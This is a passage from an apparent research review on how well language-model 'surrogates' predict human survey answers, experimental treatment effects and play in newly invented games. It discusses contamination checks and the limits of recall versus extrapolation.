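The 2026 Senate elections provided such a result, which models could not have seen in training. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares simulated survey data with averages of real polls in 14 races. The simulated data had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points in the margin between the two parties, compared with 6.4 for the polling averages on the same day. This measure counts large misses more heavily than small ones.

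The simulated polls were slightly less accurate than polls of real people, which also had large errors. With only 14 races, one extra miss of 20 points would be enough to produce the whole difference. Although the result is weak evidence that simulated polls are worse than real ones, it gives good reason to think they had not made real polls unnecessary.

It also shows little about whether a surrogate can predict change. Most states vote much as they did last time, so a model can get fairly close in many races from each state's history alone. Any test that scores only the level of opinion has the same problem. Suppose support for a policy was 50% at the training cut-off. A surrogate that answers 50% a year later has predicted no change, but it will look excellent if support has moved to 51% and poor if it has moved to 62%.

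A better test would choose questions on which opinion changed a lot after the training cut-off, and compare the predicted change with the real one. To pass, the surrogate would have to predict more accurately than a forecast of no change. GPT-3 would have failed such a test on the 2020 presidential election, where it got the direction of change wrong, though that was a much older model and a single election.

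In the experiments by Morris and colleagues, giving a model news from after its training ended didn't help. Their method may have been poor, but the task is also likely to be hard, because predicting a shift in opinion from a news story requires knowing how strongly people react to such stories, and a month of headlines doesn't contain that information. Randomised experiments measure it directly, by showing a message to some people and not to others.

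## Experiments whose results came out after the model was trained

In two large tests, language models predicted treatment effects well, including in randomised experiments whose results came out after the models' training cut-offs. This is the strongest evidence against Lee's argument.

### Simulating the participants

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans for their Nature paper, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*. The experiments had 119,330 participants in total and measured 469 effects. The original researchers had preregistered all 70, filing their plans in advance, so they couldn't easily report only the favourable results.

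The team had GPT-4 answer as a range of Americans who had seen each experiment's materials. They then calculated treatment effects as they would for people, by comparing answers between conditions.

The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of a group of people. The correlation remained high for studies not yet published or posted online by GPT-4's training cut-off, so recall can't explain the result. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.81 in a reanalysis of 156 comparisons on which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. That figure combines older and newer studies.

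Ashokkumar's team also tested predictions for 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many interventions on the same outcome. The correlations were lower across the 606 effects in these studies, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. They were probably lower partly because the interventions in a megastudy all aim at the same goal and often work about equally well, so ranking them requires finer distinctions.

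GPT-4's clearest fault was that it systematically overestimated the size of the effects. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, reports that the model's predictions were around twice as large as the real effects, and that combining them with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

### Why doubling an effect matters

Suppose a message raises support for a policy by 3 points. A surrogate that predicts a 6-point rise is off by 3 points, the same error as predicting no effect. A surrogate that doubles every effect therefore has the same squared error as one that always predicts zero, even though its predictions correlate perfectly with the real effects.

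Shao and colleagues found that GPT-4's squared error on the 156 comparisons was only 10% lower than that of always predicting zero. When they rescaled the predictions for each study using the relation between predicted and real effects in the other studies, the error was 66% lower. GPT-4's predictions therefore contained a good deal of information about which treatments work better, and researchers with results from similar experiments could correct the scale.

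But the same correction may not suit another model. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate an experiment in which Americans read that 79% of their compatriots think people should try to fight global warming. Real participants' beliefs about what other people think and do moved by 0.351 SD, while simulated participants' beliefs moved by 0.065 SD, less than a fifth as much. Halving the predicted effect, as GPT-4's results would suggest, would have made the prediction less accurate.

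Models also differ in how accurately they reproduce the size of an effect. Hoq and Weninger's *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) studied how an AI-generated accuracy label affects people's ratings of political headlines. The label accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's ratings and 17% in a small Llama model's ratings. One experiment can't establish that newer models have solved the problem, but it shows that models don't always exaggerate effects.

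When a treatment has little effect, a prediction can be close even if the model ignored the treatment. In the global warming experiment, Sonnet correctly predicted that the message would hardly change people's intentions to speak out, but a surrogate that ignored the message would have predicted the same. GPT-4's predictions passed a statistical test for being within 0.2 SD of the human effect in 58 of the 156 comparisons, but a prediction of zero also passed in 42 of those 58. The other 16 are better evidence that GPT-4 responded to the treatments, because a simulation with the same noise and no response would have produced only about 1.6 such cases.

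### Forecasting results from research plans

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested a much wider range of interventions. It used plans that economists had filed in two public registries and compared the models' forecasts with papers that first appeared in 2026. The trials, nearly all randomised, covered subjects such as AI tutoring in Sierra Leone, rewards for using less electricity at peak times, and savings and health behaviour in Kenya.

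Claude Opus 5 turned the plans into numerical questions without access to the papers. One question was by how many percentage points a pricing experiment would change the probability that a shop visitor buys something. Vivalt then matched the questions to published results and removed any question for which the paper had measured something materially different. That left 1,459 of the 14,103 questions, from 36 of the 39 papers.

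OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 as the cut-off for GPT-6 Astra, so Vivalt scored that model only on papers released from May onwards. This left 862 questions from 21 papers. The table shows the mean squared error of several forecasts on those questions, in squared SD units, with each paper counting equally.

| Forecast | Training or knowledge cut-off | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.0213 |
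| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.0299 |
| Average effect in the other papers | – | 0.0348 |
| Always zero | – | 0.0400 |

The reduction in error compared with always predicting zero is

(0.0400 − 0.0213) / 0.0400 = 47%

and compared with the average of the other papers it is

(0.0348 − 0.0213) / 0.0348 = 39%

Some of the remaining error comes from sampling error in the experiments. A trial with few participants can report an effect well above or below the true one, so even a perfect forecast of the true effect would miss the reported figure. Vivalt estimated this sampling error from the papers' standard errors and subtracted it. On the 538 questions for which this was possible, Astra's error was 0.0145, 62% below the error for zero and 55% below the error for the average.

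The forecasts were also about the right size. A line fitted to Astra's forecasts and the reported effects had a slope of 0.86, where a slope of 1 would mean the forecasts were not generally too large or too small. Half of the forecasts were within about 0.05 standard deviations of the published result.

The average of the other papers is a weak baseline, though, because those papers studied different things. It would be more sensible for a policymaker to average earlier trials of the same intervention. Vivalt estimated the error of this method from an older collection of development studies, covering 47 intervention-outcome pairs. The error was 0.0949, or 0.0352 after scaling the older effects to the size of those in the new papers. Astra's error was lower than both, but the difference from the scaled figure could be due to chance (p = 0.12), and the two sets of studies covered different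 interventions.

### Checks for leaked results

A paper's results can become public before its release, because economists present findings at seminars, mention them to journalists and list them on their websites. Vivalt searched for such disclosures and excluded every paper that had one, even if it revealed only a single outcome. The models had no web access and were required to flag any result they recalled. They flagged none for the 39 papers but flagged some for papers that Vivalt had already excluded, so this check could detect at least some leaks.

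Vivalt also removed the papers that each model forecast most accurately, since any leaked results would probably be among them. With almost half of the papers removed, every model still beat the average of the remaining papers.

Leaks from the final months before the May papers came out can't explain the older models' results. Claude Opus 4.6's training data ended about eight months before the first of those papers, and its error was only slightly larger than Astra's. GPT-5.1's training data ended more than a year and a half before the papers, and it still did 25% better than predicting zero.

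Some plans contained useful hints. For example, the plan for a study of racial discrimination in nursing home admissions included pilot results showing gaps of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points. When Vivalt dropped papers with pilot results and two other kinds of potentially revealing information, 16 papers remained. Astra's error on those papers was 0.025, about half the error from predicting zero (0.049).

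### Knowing which forecasts to doubt

Each model also gave a range meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, between 74.7% and 82.9% of results fell inside the range. GPT-5.1 was overconfident, and only 65.3% of results fell inside its ranges. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so a user could tell to some extent which forecasts to trust less.

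This partly answers Lee's objection that nobody knows when a model is right. By contrast, GPT-5's reported confidence in its moral ratings was almost unrelated to their accuracy. But the ranges were accurate only on average, across a particular group of trials. An unusual trial could still fall far outside a narrow range with little effect on the average.

The selection of trials also favoured the models. Each trial had a detailed plan and results that Vivalt could match to it, and models tended to do better when the plan was longer. A manager with a two-line description of a new product shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

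### Predicting people and predicting research

Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 as a stand-in for people. Vivalt instead had models read the experiment's plan and forecast the result directly, as an economist might, without asking them to answer as a saver in Kenya or a pupil in Sierra Leone.

An economist who has read fifty trials of reminder messages, and seen that their effects are usually small, can predict a small effect in the next trial without imagining how any participant would respond. Language models were trained on a great deal of such research, so their success in Vivalt's test may come from patterns in earlier results. That success is only indirect evidence that they could produce the right answers when standing in for participants.

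Before Vivalt's test, *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested how well GPT-4 could forecast the findings of a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

GPT-4's simulated effects were twice as large as the real ones, and Astra's forecasts did not exaggerate effects that much. This doesn't show that forecasting is better than simulation, because the two tests used different models and different experiments. A fair comparison would have one model both simulate the participants and forecast the results for the same set of unpublished experiments. If the forecasts were much better, companies that simulate thousands of customers might get better predictions by asking the model one direct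 question.

Further training on participants' data doesn't necessarily fix simulated treatment effects either. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) examines models fine-tuned on data from behavioural trials. The synthetic participants could be ranked usefully when their profiles contained enough information. However, their treatment effects largely copied differences already present in the pilot data and didn't supply the effect size the trial was meant to measure.

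### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

Companies that sell surrogates often validate them by showing that their answers resemble people's. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether this resemblance indicates that surrogates estimate treatment effects accurately. They used a climate change experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries and 11 interventions, such as writing a letter to future generations. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and how many trees participants earned by doing a task.

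Three small language models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, answered as each participant. Their answers were off by an average of 24.3 to 26.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Two standard regression models that Li and Ji had fitted to human answers did about as well, with errors of 23.0 and 23.7 points. But the language models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, while the regressions' estimates were off by only 4.3 to 4.4.

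To improve the prompts, the researchers then chose those that best reproduced the answers of people who had received no intervention, as a company without experimental results would have to do. The method that did this best added real answers from six similar participants in the same condition to the prompt. It made predictions of individual answers more accurate, but predictions of treatment effects became less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's predictions of tree planting, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

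Another method had the models first infer each person's values and sense of obligation. It didn't consistently improve individual answers, so a company judging it by those answers might well have rejected it. Yet it gave the most accurate estimates of treatment effects for all three models, with errors of 5.4 to 5.8 points.

Li and Ji found part of the explanation in how the models connected beliefs to actions. The correlation between belief in climate change and tree planting was only 0.11 among people, but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's basic simulation. The model predicted that people who cared more about the climate would do more for it, which wasn't true of most participants. When Li and Ji reversed the argument of a message, GPT-4o-mini's predicted effects on attitudes generally fell, as expected, but its predictions of tree planting changed in no consistent direction.

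These findings are compatible with those of Ashokkumar and colleagues, whose surrogate also got the effect sizes wrong, and Li and Ji tested small models on a single topic. But their results do show that reproducing customers' survey answers is not enough evidence that digital twins can predict how an advertisement will affect those customers.

### Interactions, null results and groups

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. The models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects (the overall effects of a treatment) but only 46–63% of the interactions, where a treatment's effect depends on something else, as when praise encourages new employees but not experienced ones.

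The models also produced significant effects in 68–83% of the cases where people had shown none. This makes the success rate for main effects less impressive. If a model produces an effect about three-quarters of the time whether or not people show one, its result is weak evidence of whether an effect exists, though the direction it predicts can still be useful.

Recalling published results may also have helped the models. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study* says the experiments came from top journals over the previous decade, so many of the results could have been in the models' training data.

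A model may fail to reproduce an interaction because the original finding was false. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) reports an even larger gap, with 76% of main effects but only 27% of interactions reproduced, and notes that repeat studies with people show a similar pattern. Interactions take more participants to detect, so more of the original interaction findings may have been false.

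In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied groups rather than individuals. They compared simulated results with human results from 2022 experiments on three biases in foreign policy decisions, such as taking more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved. Some people decided alone, some discussed the choice as equals, and others advised a leader who made the decision. The researchers replaced each group member with a GPT-4o agent that had a persona and could read and post messages in a shared chat.

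The simulation correctly predicted the direction of five of the six effects, which covered three biases in two kinds of group. Random guessing would do at least as well 11% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. The human results were also public well before the test, and the lives-lost problem is one of the most famous in psychology.

The simulation was much less successful at predicting who would respond most. Zhu and colleagues tested 108 combinations of a treatment and a personal characteristic for individual decisions. In 91 of them, neither the human nor the simulated results showed a significant difference. The human results showed six significant differences and the simulated results showed eleven, with none in common. Always predicting no difference would have matched the human results in 102 combinations.

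The researchers also tested whether simulated answers could improve an estimate from a small human sample. With a quarter of the human data, the average error in the estimated treatment effect was about 0.086 without the simulations and 0.085 with the best method of adding them. The simulations may help someone choose which experiment to run, but here they hardly reduced the number of human participants needed.

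### Refutation or interpolation

The post-cut-off results can be read as refuting Lee. Vivalt's trials involved new interventions in many countries, and the models predicted how large the effects would be and roughly how uncertain those predictions were. A definition of "predicting behaviour in new settings" that excluded these results would also exclude much of what governments want to know.

The other reading is that the results were new but the settings were familiar. Researchers had run many trials of tutoring, reminders and information about other people's opinions before 2026, and another such trial falls within the range of what they had already tested. Vivalt comes close to this view when asking what economists gain from research whose results a model can already forecast so well. The comparison with averages of earlier trials doesn't rule this reading out either, because it doesn't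 establish that the models do better than careful interpolation would.

Existing scores can't be used to tell whether a model is interpolating from similar trials, because they average familiar and unfamiliar trials together. To separate these trials, researchers could have economists count, before anyone makes a forecast, how many earlier trials tested a similar intervention on a similar outcome. Suppose that for trials with many close predecessors, a model's error is 60% lower than the error from predicting zero. If the reduction shrinks to 5% for trials with no close predecessors, the model was interpolating, but if it stays near 50%, interpolation is a poor explanation. Human experts should forecast the same trials to check whether the unfamiliar ones are harder to predict in general.

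The most revealing trials would be those that contradict earlier results. If bonuses have increased effort in twenty workplaces, the average of those results predicts an increase in the next one. A model that had learned why bonuses work might predict that they would offend volunteers at a charity and reduce effort. Such reversals are rare, and 21 papers are too few to contain many, but economists keep registering trials, so the test could run for years.

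The economists have to count precedents before the model's forecasts are scored, because almost any trial looks familiar to someone who looks for precedents afterwards. One of the studies in Vivalt's wider sample examined school phone bans enforced with lockable pouches. A critic could explain a good forecast of the effects by saying that schools have always restricted distractions, and a bad one by saying that nobody had studied pouches on this scale. Since the critic's argument would fit either result, the trial wouldn't test it.

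Lee criticises surrogates because there is no measure of distance between tasks, but without one, critics also cannot show that the successful forecasts were all close to known cases. The successes do show that a user can learn something about the next experiment from a model's record on past ones. That may be all a user needs to know for a trial with many precedents. It helps much less with a trial that has none, so some researchers have started inventing games unlike any on record.

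## Newly invented games: adding theory to the model's instructions

Manning and Horton designed a family of 883,320 games, almost all of which nobody had played before, to test whether surrogates could predict how people would play them. Language models given only the rules had already done badly on one unfamiliar game, the 11–20 money request game. The researchers therefore added a theory of how people make such choices to the model's instructions and had the model apply it to each new set of rules.

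### Why a prompt can fit one game and fail in another

Anyone who tries enough prompts will find one that reproduces a particular set of human answers. Manning and Horton illustrate why this is a problem with the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money with another player who has no say. Suppose that eight people with $20 to divide offer between $6 and $9, while a model with no special instructions offers $3 or $4. Telling the model "You randomly choose numbers between 6 and 9" brings its offers into the human range. But in a $5 game, where people offer $1 or $2, the same instruction makes the model offer more money than it has.

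The instruction "You are self-interested but fair" could also produce offers of $6 to $9 out of $20, and it still makes sense when there is only $5 to divide. It also applies to games without a dictator, such as one where three players each decide how much of their $5 to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter triples and divides equally.

Holding back some of the data, the usual safeguard against overfitting, would not reveal that the prompt is bad. If the researchers chose it using four of the eight people, it would fit the other four equally well, because all eight played the same game. The researchers could tell the two prompts apart only by testing them on a different game. Similarly, in the lottery experiments, flexible models transferred well to new people but badly to new lotteries.

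### From one game to its variants

Manning and Horton write candidate prompts based on a theory. They find the mixture of prompts that best fits human data from one game, then test that mixture, unchanged, on a structurally different game that people have also played. They can then use a mixture that passes this test to predict how people will play new games.

For the 11–20 game the theory was level-k reasoning, so most of their ten prompts told GPT-4o how many steps ahead it thinks. It played the game 100 times with each prompt. The prediction of a mixture is

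P(x) = Σ wᵢ × Pᵢ(x)

where Pᵢ(x) is the share of requests for x under prompt i, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The researchers chose the weights that brought P closest to the choices of the 108 students in the original study. A prompt for someone who thinks one to three steps ahead received 47% of the weight, and one for someone who thinks between zero and five steps ahead received 34%. Another 11% went to choosing low numbers at random.

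The mixture contains different kinds of player, so its answers vary, as people's do. The researchers measured its error using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the share of people who made a request and q is the share of simulated players who did. The divergence is zero when the two match exactly and becomes very large if simulated players almost never make a choice that people often make.

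| Version of the 11–20 game | GPT-4o without extra instructions | Level-k mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Basic (used to choose the weights) | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Costless | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| Cycle | 0.95 | 0.28 |

The costless and cycle versions are the strongest test, because people play them differently from the basic game and the researchers had not used them to choose the weights.

For comparison, Manning and Horton built mixtures of prompts unrelated to strategy. One set told GPT-4o that it was a historical figure. The best mixture, 89% Julius Caesar and 11% Confucius, barely improved the fit to the basic game. Another set told each simulated player which number to pick. These prompts reproduced the students' choices perfectly in the basic game, but they gave the same answers in the other two versions, where people had changed theirs, and did worse in both than GPT-4o with no extra instructions.

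### Four new games

The researchers then invented four games and recruited 955 people online to play them. Three were the basic, costless and cycle versions with numbers from 1 to 10 instead of 11 to 20, and the fourth used numbers from 1 to 7. The researchers registered the prompts in advance and collected the model's answers before anyone played.

The level-k mixture reduced the KL divergence by 53–73% compared with GPT-4o without extra instructions. In two of the games, it also predicted the new players' choices better than the original students' choices did, even after those were adjusted for the new range. People playing the new basic version most often chose 8, two below the maximum, while the students had most often chosen three below it. So even human data from an almost identical game can predict choices imperfectly.

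The size of the improvement depends partly on the measure. In the costless version, GPT-4o did slightly better without the extra instructions when measured by Wasserstein distance. The new games were also similar to the old ones, and someone who thinks two steps ahead can count down from 10 as easily as from 20. A harder test needed games that differed more from the originals.

### A random sample of 1,500 games

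The 883,320 games differ in the range of numbers, the points for each number, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it. In one game, each player chooses a number from 7 to 22 and receives that many points plus one. Both get 2 more points if their numbers differ by more than 4. Other games reward players for choosing the same number, or let only one of them win the bonus.

Manning and Horton drew 1,500 of these games at random and recruited 4,500 people, about three for each game. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained. The simulated players used the same ten prompts as before, with weights based only on the students' choices in the basic 11–20 game. The researchers had fixed those weights months before they created the new games.

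They compared the mixture with GPT-4o without extra instructions, with Nash equilibrium and with the cognitive hierarchy model. In this relative of level-k theory, some players choose at random and others give the best reply to a mix of players who think fewer steps ahead. The model's one parameter, the average number of steps, came from earlier research.

For each human choice, the researchers divided the probability the mixture gave it by the probability a competing model gave it. They averaged the logarithms of these ratios, first within each game and then across games. Against GPT-4o without extra instructions, the average was 0.43, which corresponds to a ratio of e^0.43 = 1.54. At that ratio, a choice to which GPT-4o alone gave a probability of 0.13 would get 0.20 from the mixture. The ratio was 1.48 against the cognitive hierarchy model and 1.38 against equilibrium.

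These figures depend on the researchers' assumption that players follow each model 80% of the time and choose at random the other 20%. Without it, the ratio would be infinite if a competing model gave a probability of zero to something a person did. The researchers exempted the cognitive hierarchy model, which already includes random players. They also repeated the analysis with other amounts of random play, and the table converts their results into ratios.

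| Competitor | 5% random play | 20% random play | 30% random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra instructions | 1.95 | 1.54 | 1.41 |
| Cognitive hierarchy model | 1.35 | 1.48 | 1.51 |
| Nash equilibrium | 2.52 | 1.38 | 1.18 |
| Equal probability for every number | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.24 |

The mixture won every comparison, but its advantage over equal probabilities was small. With 20% random play, giving every number the same probability would have beaten the other three competitors. Equal probabilities would have given people's choices about 1.26 times the probability that GPT-4o alone did (1.54 / 1.22), which is more than half of the mixture's advantage over GPT-4o on the logarithmic scale. The improvement therefore came more from avoiding confident mistakes than from predicting which numbers people prefer.

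The older theories were also better at naming the single most likely choice. Equilibrium's top choice matched what people did 30.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the cognitive hierarchy model, 24.3% for the mixture and 16.8% for GPT-4o alone. When each method could name three numbers, the mixture was ahead, at 52.9% compared with about 49.5% for each theory. The mixture is therefore more useful for estimating how answers will spread than for guessing the most popular one.

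The researchers registered most of this analysis in advance but added the cognitive hierarchy model later, at readers' suggestion. Both researchers have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software ran the simulations.

### What the random sample supports

A poll of 1,500 randomly chosen voters can estimate the opinion of a whole country, including people who weren't questioned. Manning and Horton apply the same reasoning to games. The games people played were drawn at random, so the average advantage in the sample estimates the average across the whole family. The standard error they report gives a 95% interval of about 1.48 to 1.59 for the ratio of 1.54. Three players per game are enough to estimate this average because the errors in individual games largely average out.

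This partly answers Lee's objection that nobody can validate predictions for a setting without human data. Almost none of the 883,320 games has human data, but a researcher can still estimate how well a method predicts them on average. The lottery study by Andrews and colleagues offered a similar guarantee about error in an unseen domain, but it had to assume that existing experiments resembled random draws from a common pool. Manning and Horton built the pool themselves, so they could draw from it at random. They had to define it before seeing the results, because otherwise they could have left out the kinds of games their method predicted badly.

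The guarantee covers the average, not any particular game, and it depends on how the researchers drew the sample. A mistake in removing duplicate games made some kinds of game more likely to be chosen than others. Manning and Horton call the effect very minor, but judging by their figures, seven of the eleven bonus rules, which account for about 30% of the games, supplied about 60% of the sample. Correcting this would probably change the ratios without reversing the result, since the mixture was not significantly worse than any competitor under any bonus rule.

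The calculation applies only to games in the family, so it gives no estimate for games with three players or repeated rounds, or for consumer choices such as which brand of shampoo to buy. Drawing another 10,000 games from the family would make the estimate more precise but would not extend it to other games. The result is also limited to GPT-4o and the online participants who played, so a different population or model would need its own test.

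### Instructions about sharing money

Manning and Horton tried the same approach on choices about dividing money. This time the prompt gave the model scores from 1 to 10 for how heavily to weigh its own payoff, the total payoff and equality. They chose the scores using six simple decisions from an older experiment and checked them on 20 two-stage games. Then they invented eight decisions affecting three people and recruited 494 participants.

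With the theory in its instructions, GPT-4o's predictions of the share of people choosing an option in the new decisions were off by an average of 20.6 percentage points, compared with 25.9 without it. The theory reduced the error by about 21%, whereas in the original six decisions it had cut the error by more than half, from 42 points to 20. The reduction was smaller because GPT-4o alone was more accurate on the new decisions, while the theory-based predictions were about as accurate as before. Prompts that gave the model scores for its swimming ability, love of taxidermy and love of a television comedy did not help, and their error was 26.4 points.

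### Learning descriptions from earlier players

A researcher may not know which theory to put in the prompt. Na and colleagues therefore used data on earlier players to choose which descriptions to use. They listed possible features from research on each of three kinds of game: shared-pot games, bargaining over chips and money-request games. They then used a language model to score each feature from 0 to 10 based on earlier players' records, but only where a record contained direct evidence. In a shared-pot game, for example, a player who contributed 20, 20 and 18, then 4 after two others gave nothing, might score 8 for withdrawing when others behave badly.

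Another model, GPT-5 mini, then simulated games with these profiles in its prompts. The researchers picked the feature that most improved the match with human results, then tested it on different people playing under different rules. The money-request games came from Manning and Horton's experiment, and the researchers used 596 to choose features and 884 others to test them. As before, a score of 0 means the simulation did no better than an uninformed guess, and 100 means it matched human results as closely as two human samples match each other.

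| Description in the prompt | Shared pot | Bargaining | Money request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 40.5 | 12.2 |
| Best general-purpose persona | 18.6 | 50.8 | 37.1 |
| Best single feature from the same kind of game | 65.5 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| All features from the same kind of game | 62.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 |

In the shared-pot games, the best feature was withdrawal after bad behaviour; in bargaining, it was a preference for large packages of chips; and in the money-request games, it was sensitivity to payoffs. Adding all the other features brought no clear benefit, and in bargaining it made the predictions worse. Features that helped in the earlier games also tended to help under the new rules, so researchers could tell in advance which ones were worth using.

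Profiles were much less reliable when Na and colleagues moved them between kinds of game. Single-feature profiles from the shared-pot and bargaining games both improved predictions of money requests, but the money-request profile reduced the shared-pot score from −1.0 to −68.0, far below an uninformed guess. The other three transfers made no clear difference. The money-request profile may have transferred poorly because it is usually based on a single choice, while the other profiles are based on a series of actions. A simulated player told only that it is sensitive to payoffs may also keep money that many real people would contribute.

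The money-request result needs an important qualification within its own family of games, because Na and colleagues combined the answers from all games with the same bonus rule before comparing them with people's. If people chose high numbers in one game and low numbers in another, a simulation that swapped the two would still match the combined answers perfectly. When the researchers compared each game separately, the simulation without a profile came closer to people's choices than the best single feature did, with an average distance of 0.27 compared with 0.32.

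The separate comparison used only one simulated answer per game, which unfairly favours a model that always gives a typical answer over one whose answers vary realistically. Even so, the profiles have not been shown to predict how people respond to a particular change in the rules, which someone designing a new incentive would need to know.

A description that seems relevant in theory may not help either. Depth of reasoning, the idea behind Manning and Horton's successful prompts, ranked only fifth of the seven features for money-request games. This may be because it is seldom possible to tell from a single number how many steps ahead a person has thought, so the profiles often couldn't include it. Manning and Horton avoided the problem by writing the levels of reasoning themselves and fitting the mixture of levels to a whole group.

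The benefit also depends on the model, and better models may need less help in some games. When Na and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to simulate the players, it scored 91.6 in bargaining without a profile, although about a quarter of its games were unusable. Adding a profile raised its score from 57.2 to 76.3 in the money-request games and from −9.3 to 58.6 in the shared-pot games, where it still needed a lot of help.

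### Who supplies the generating principle

The best results in these experiments depended on knowledge from outside the language model. Economists supplied the theory of level-k reasoning, and the students' choices determined how many simulated players would think one, two or three steps ahead. Without that help, GPT-4o predicted choices in the 1,500 games less accurately than assigning equal probability to each option. Its success with help is therefore not evidence that it had discovered the generating principle, and Lee's doubts about surrogates with ordinary prompts remain reasonable.

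GPT-4o could nevertheless read the rules of a new game and act on an instruction to think one to three steps ahead, without a new formula for each game. The formal theory could not be applied this way, because to use level-k reasoning an economist first has to decide what a player who doesn't think ahead would choose. In the 11–20 game the obvious choice is 20, but many of the invented games have no obvious choice, and Manning and Horton knew of no mechanical rule for working out what such a player would do.

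The researchers infer that the model has learned how such instructions relate to human behaviour. That is plausible, but almost any mixture of varied prompts might have improved somewhat on GPT-4o's repetitive answers. They did not test the prompts without theory on the 1,500 games, a comparison that would have shown how much of the gain came from the theory.

*Automated Social Science* (Manning, Zhu and Horton, 2026), an earlier study of simulated auctions, reports a similar result. A language model predicted the final prices inaccurately when asked directly, but its predictions improved greatly when the researchers gave it a causal model they had fitted to the simulations.

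A theory in the prompt narrows what the model is likely to predict, rather like the restriction that led a network to represent gravity in the orbit experiments. But the model may apply the theory even when it does not suit the new setting, as the money-request profile's effect on the shared-pot games suggests.

A theory can sometimes predict behaviour well without a language model to apply it. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, programmed a theory in which beginners look only one move ahead and imagine a few rounds of play. It predicted people's judgments of who would win 121 board games, most of them new to the participants, about as well as the variation in those judgments allowed. But the researchers had to write the theory and the games as computer code, whereas a language model can work from rules in ordinary English.

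Using Manning and Horton's method for a new product would require a theory of what drives the purchase, along with human data from at least two related but different settings. Economists had both for the money-request games. For an unfamiliar product, experts may disagree about which theory applies, and testing the theories on older products may not show which is right. Manning and Horton accept that using any prompt in a new setting involves "an unavoidable inductive leap". Their method makes the assumption behind that leap explicit, so that others can challenge it before anyone relies on the prediction.

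## What passing each kind of test allows a user to conclude

A surrogate's high score on an earlier test is useful only if the planned use resembles that test. The test may be of recall, interpolation or extrapolation, and passing each kind justifies a different use.

### Recall: looking up known findings

To test recall, a researcher asks the model for findings that were probably in its training data and compares the answers with the published sources. For example, the researcher might ask for one figure from each of 100 well-known polls. If the model gets 95 right, people can reasonably use it to look up figures from other well-known polls, though they should check important figures against the source. They shouldn't expect the same accuracy for obscure polls, which fewer texts mention.

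The usual mistake is to treat the result of a recall test as a prediction. This can easily happen with digital twins. Hou and Wang (2026) point out in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* that if a person's interview already contains the answer to a test question, the twin is only retrieving it.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) explain in *Large Language Models* why a prediction test needs data the model cannot have seen. Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of the questions it has memorised and 60% of others. If it has memorised half of the test questions, it will score 77.5% on the test but only 60% on new questions. Nobody can correct the test score without knowing which questions the model had memorised, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training data.

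### Checks for contamination

One check is to ask the model for the experiment's instructions, as Gao and colleagues did with the 11–20 game. If the model recites them, its training data evidently included the experiment, though perhaps not the results. The data may still have included a description of the experiment even if the model can't recite the instructions.

Another check is to give the model the start of a passage and ask it to continue. Ludwig and colleagues took descriptions of 10,000 bills from the US Congress and gave GPT-4o the first half of each description. It completed 344 descriptions word for word, which is strong evidence that its training data included those bills. Its failure to complete the others doesn't show that they were absent, because a model can learn from a text without memorising it.

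A model can also memorise a bill's wording without memorising whether it passed. GPT-4o correctly predicted the House of Representatives result for 91.2% of the bills, which Ludwig and colleagues attribute to contamination. But only 7.4% of the bills passed the House, so predicting failure every time would have been right for 92.6%. The model's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it had memorised the results, even though some of the bills were clearly in its training data.

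Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, ran a similar check at the music-streaming company Spotify. They gave GPT-4o-mini the first four words of 300 headlines from Upworthy, a website that had tested different headlines on its visitors, and had it complete them. On a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1, the completions averaged 0.09 and none scored above 0.5. The model had probably not memorised the headlines, but its training data might still have included articles about which kinds of headline worked for Upworthy.

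Telling a model to ignore what it learned about later events doesn't solve the problem. With that instruction, GPT-4o still completed 330 bills exactly. On a set of 10,000 financial headlines, the number of exact completions rose from 60 to 73.

Researchers can also look for suspiciously high scores on famous material. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measure a model's accuracy by the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally accurate estimate:

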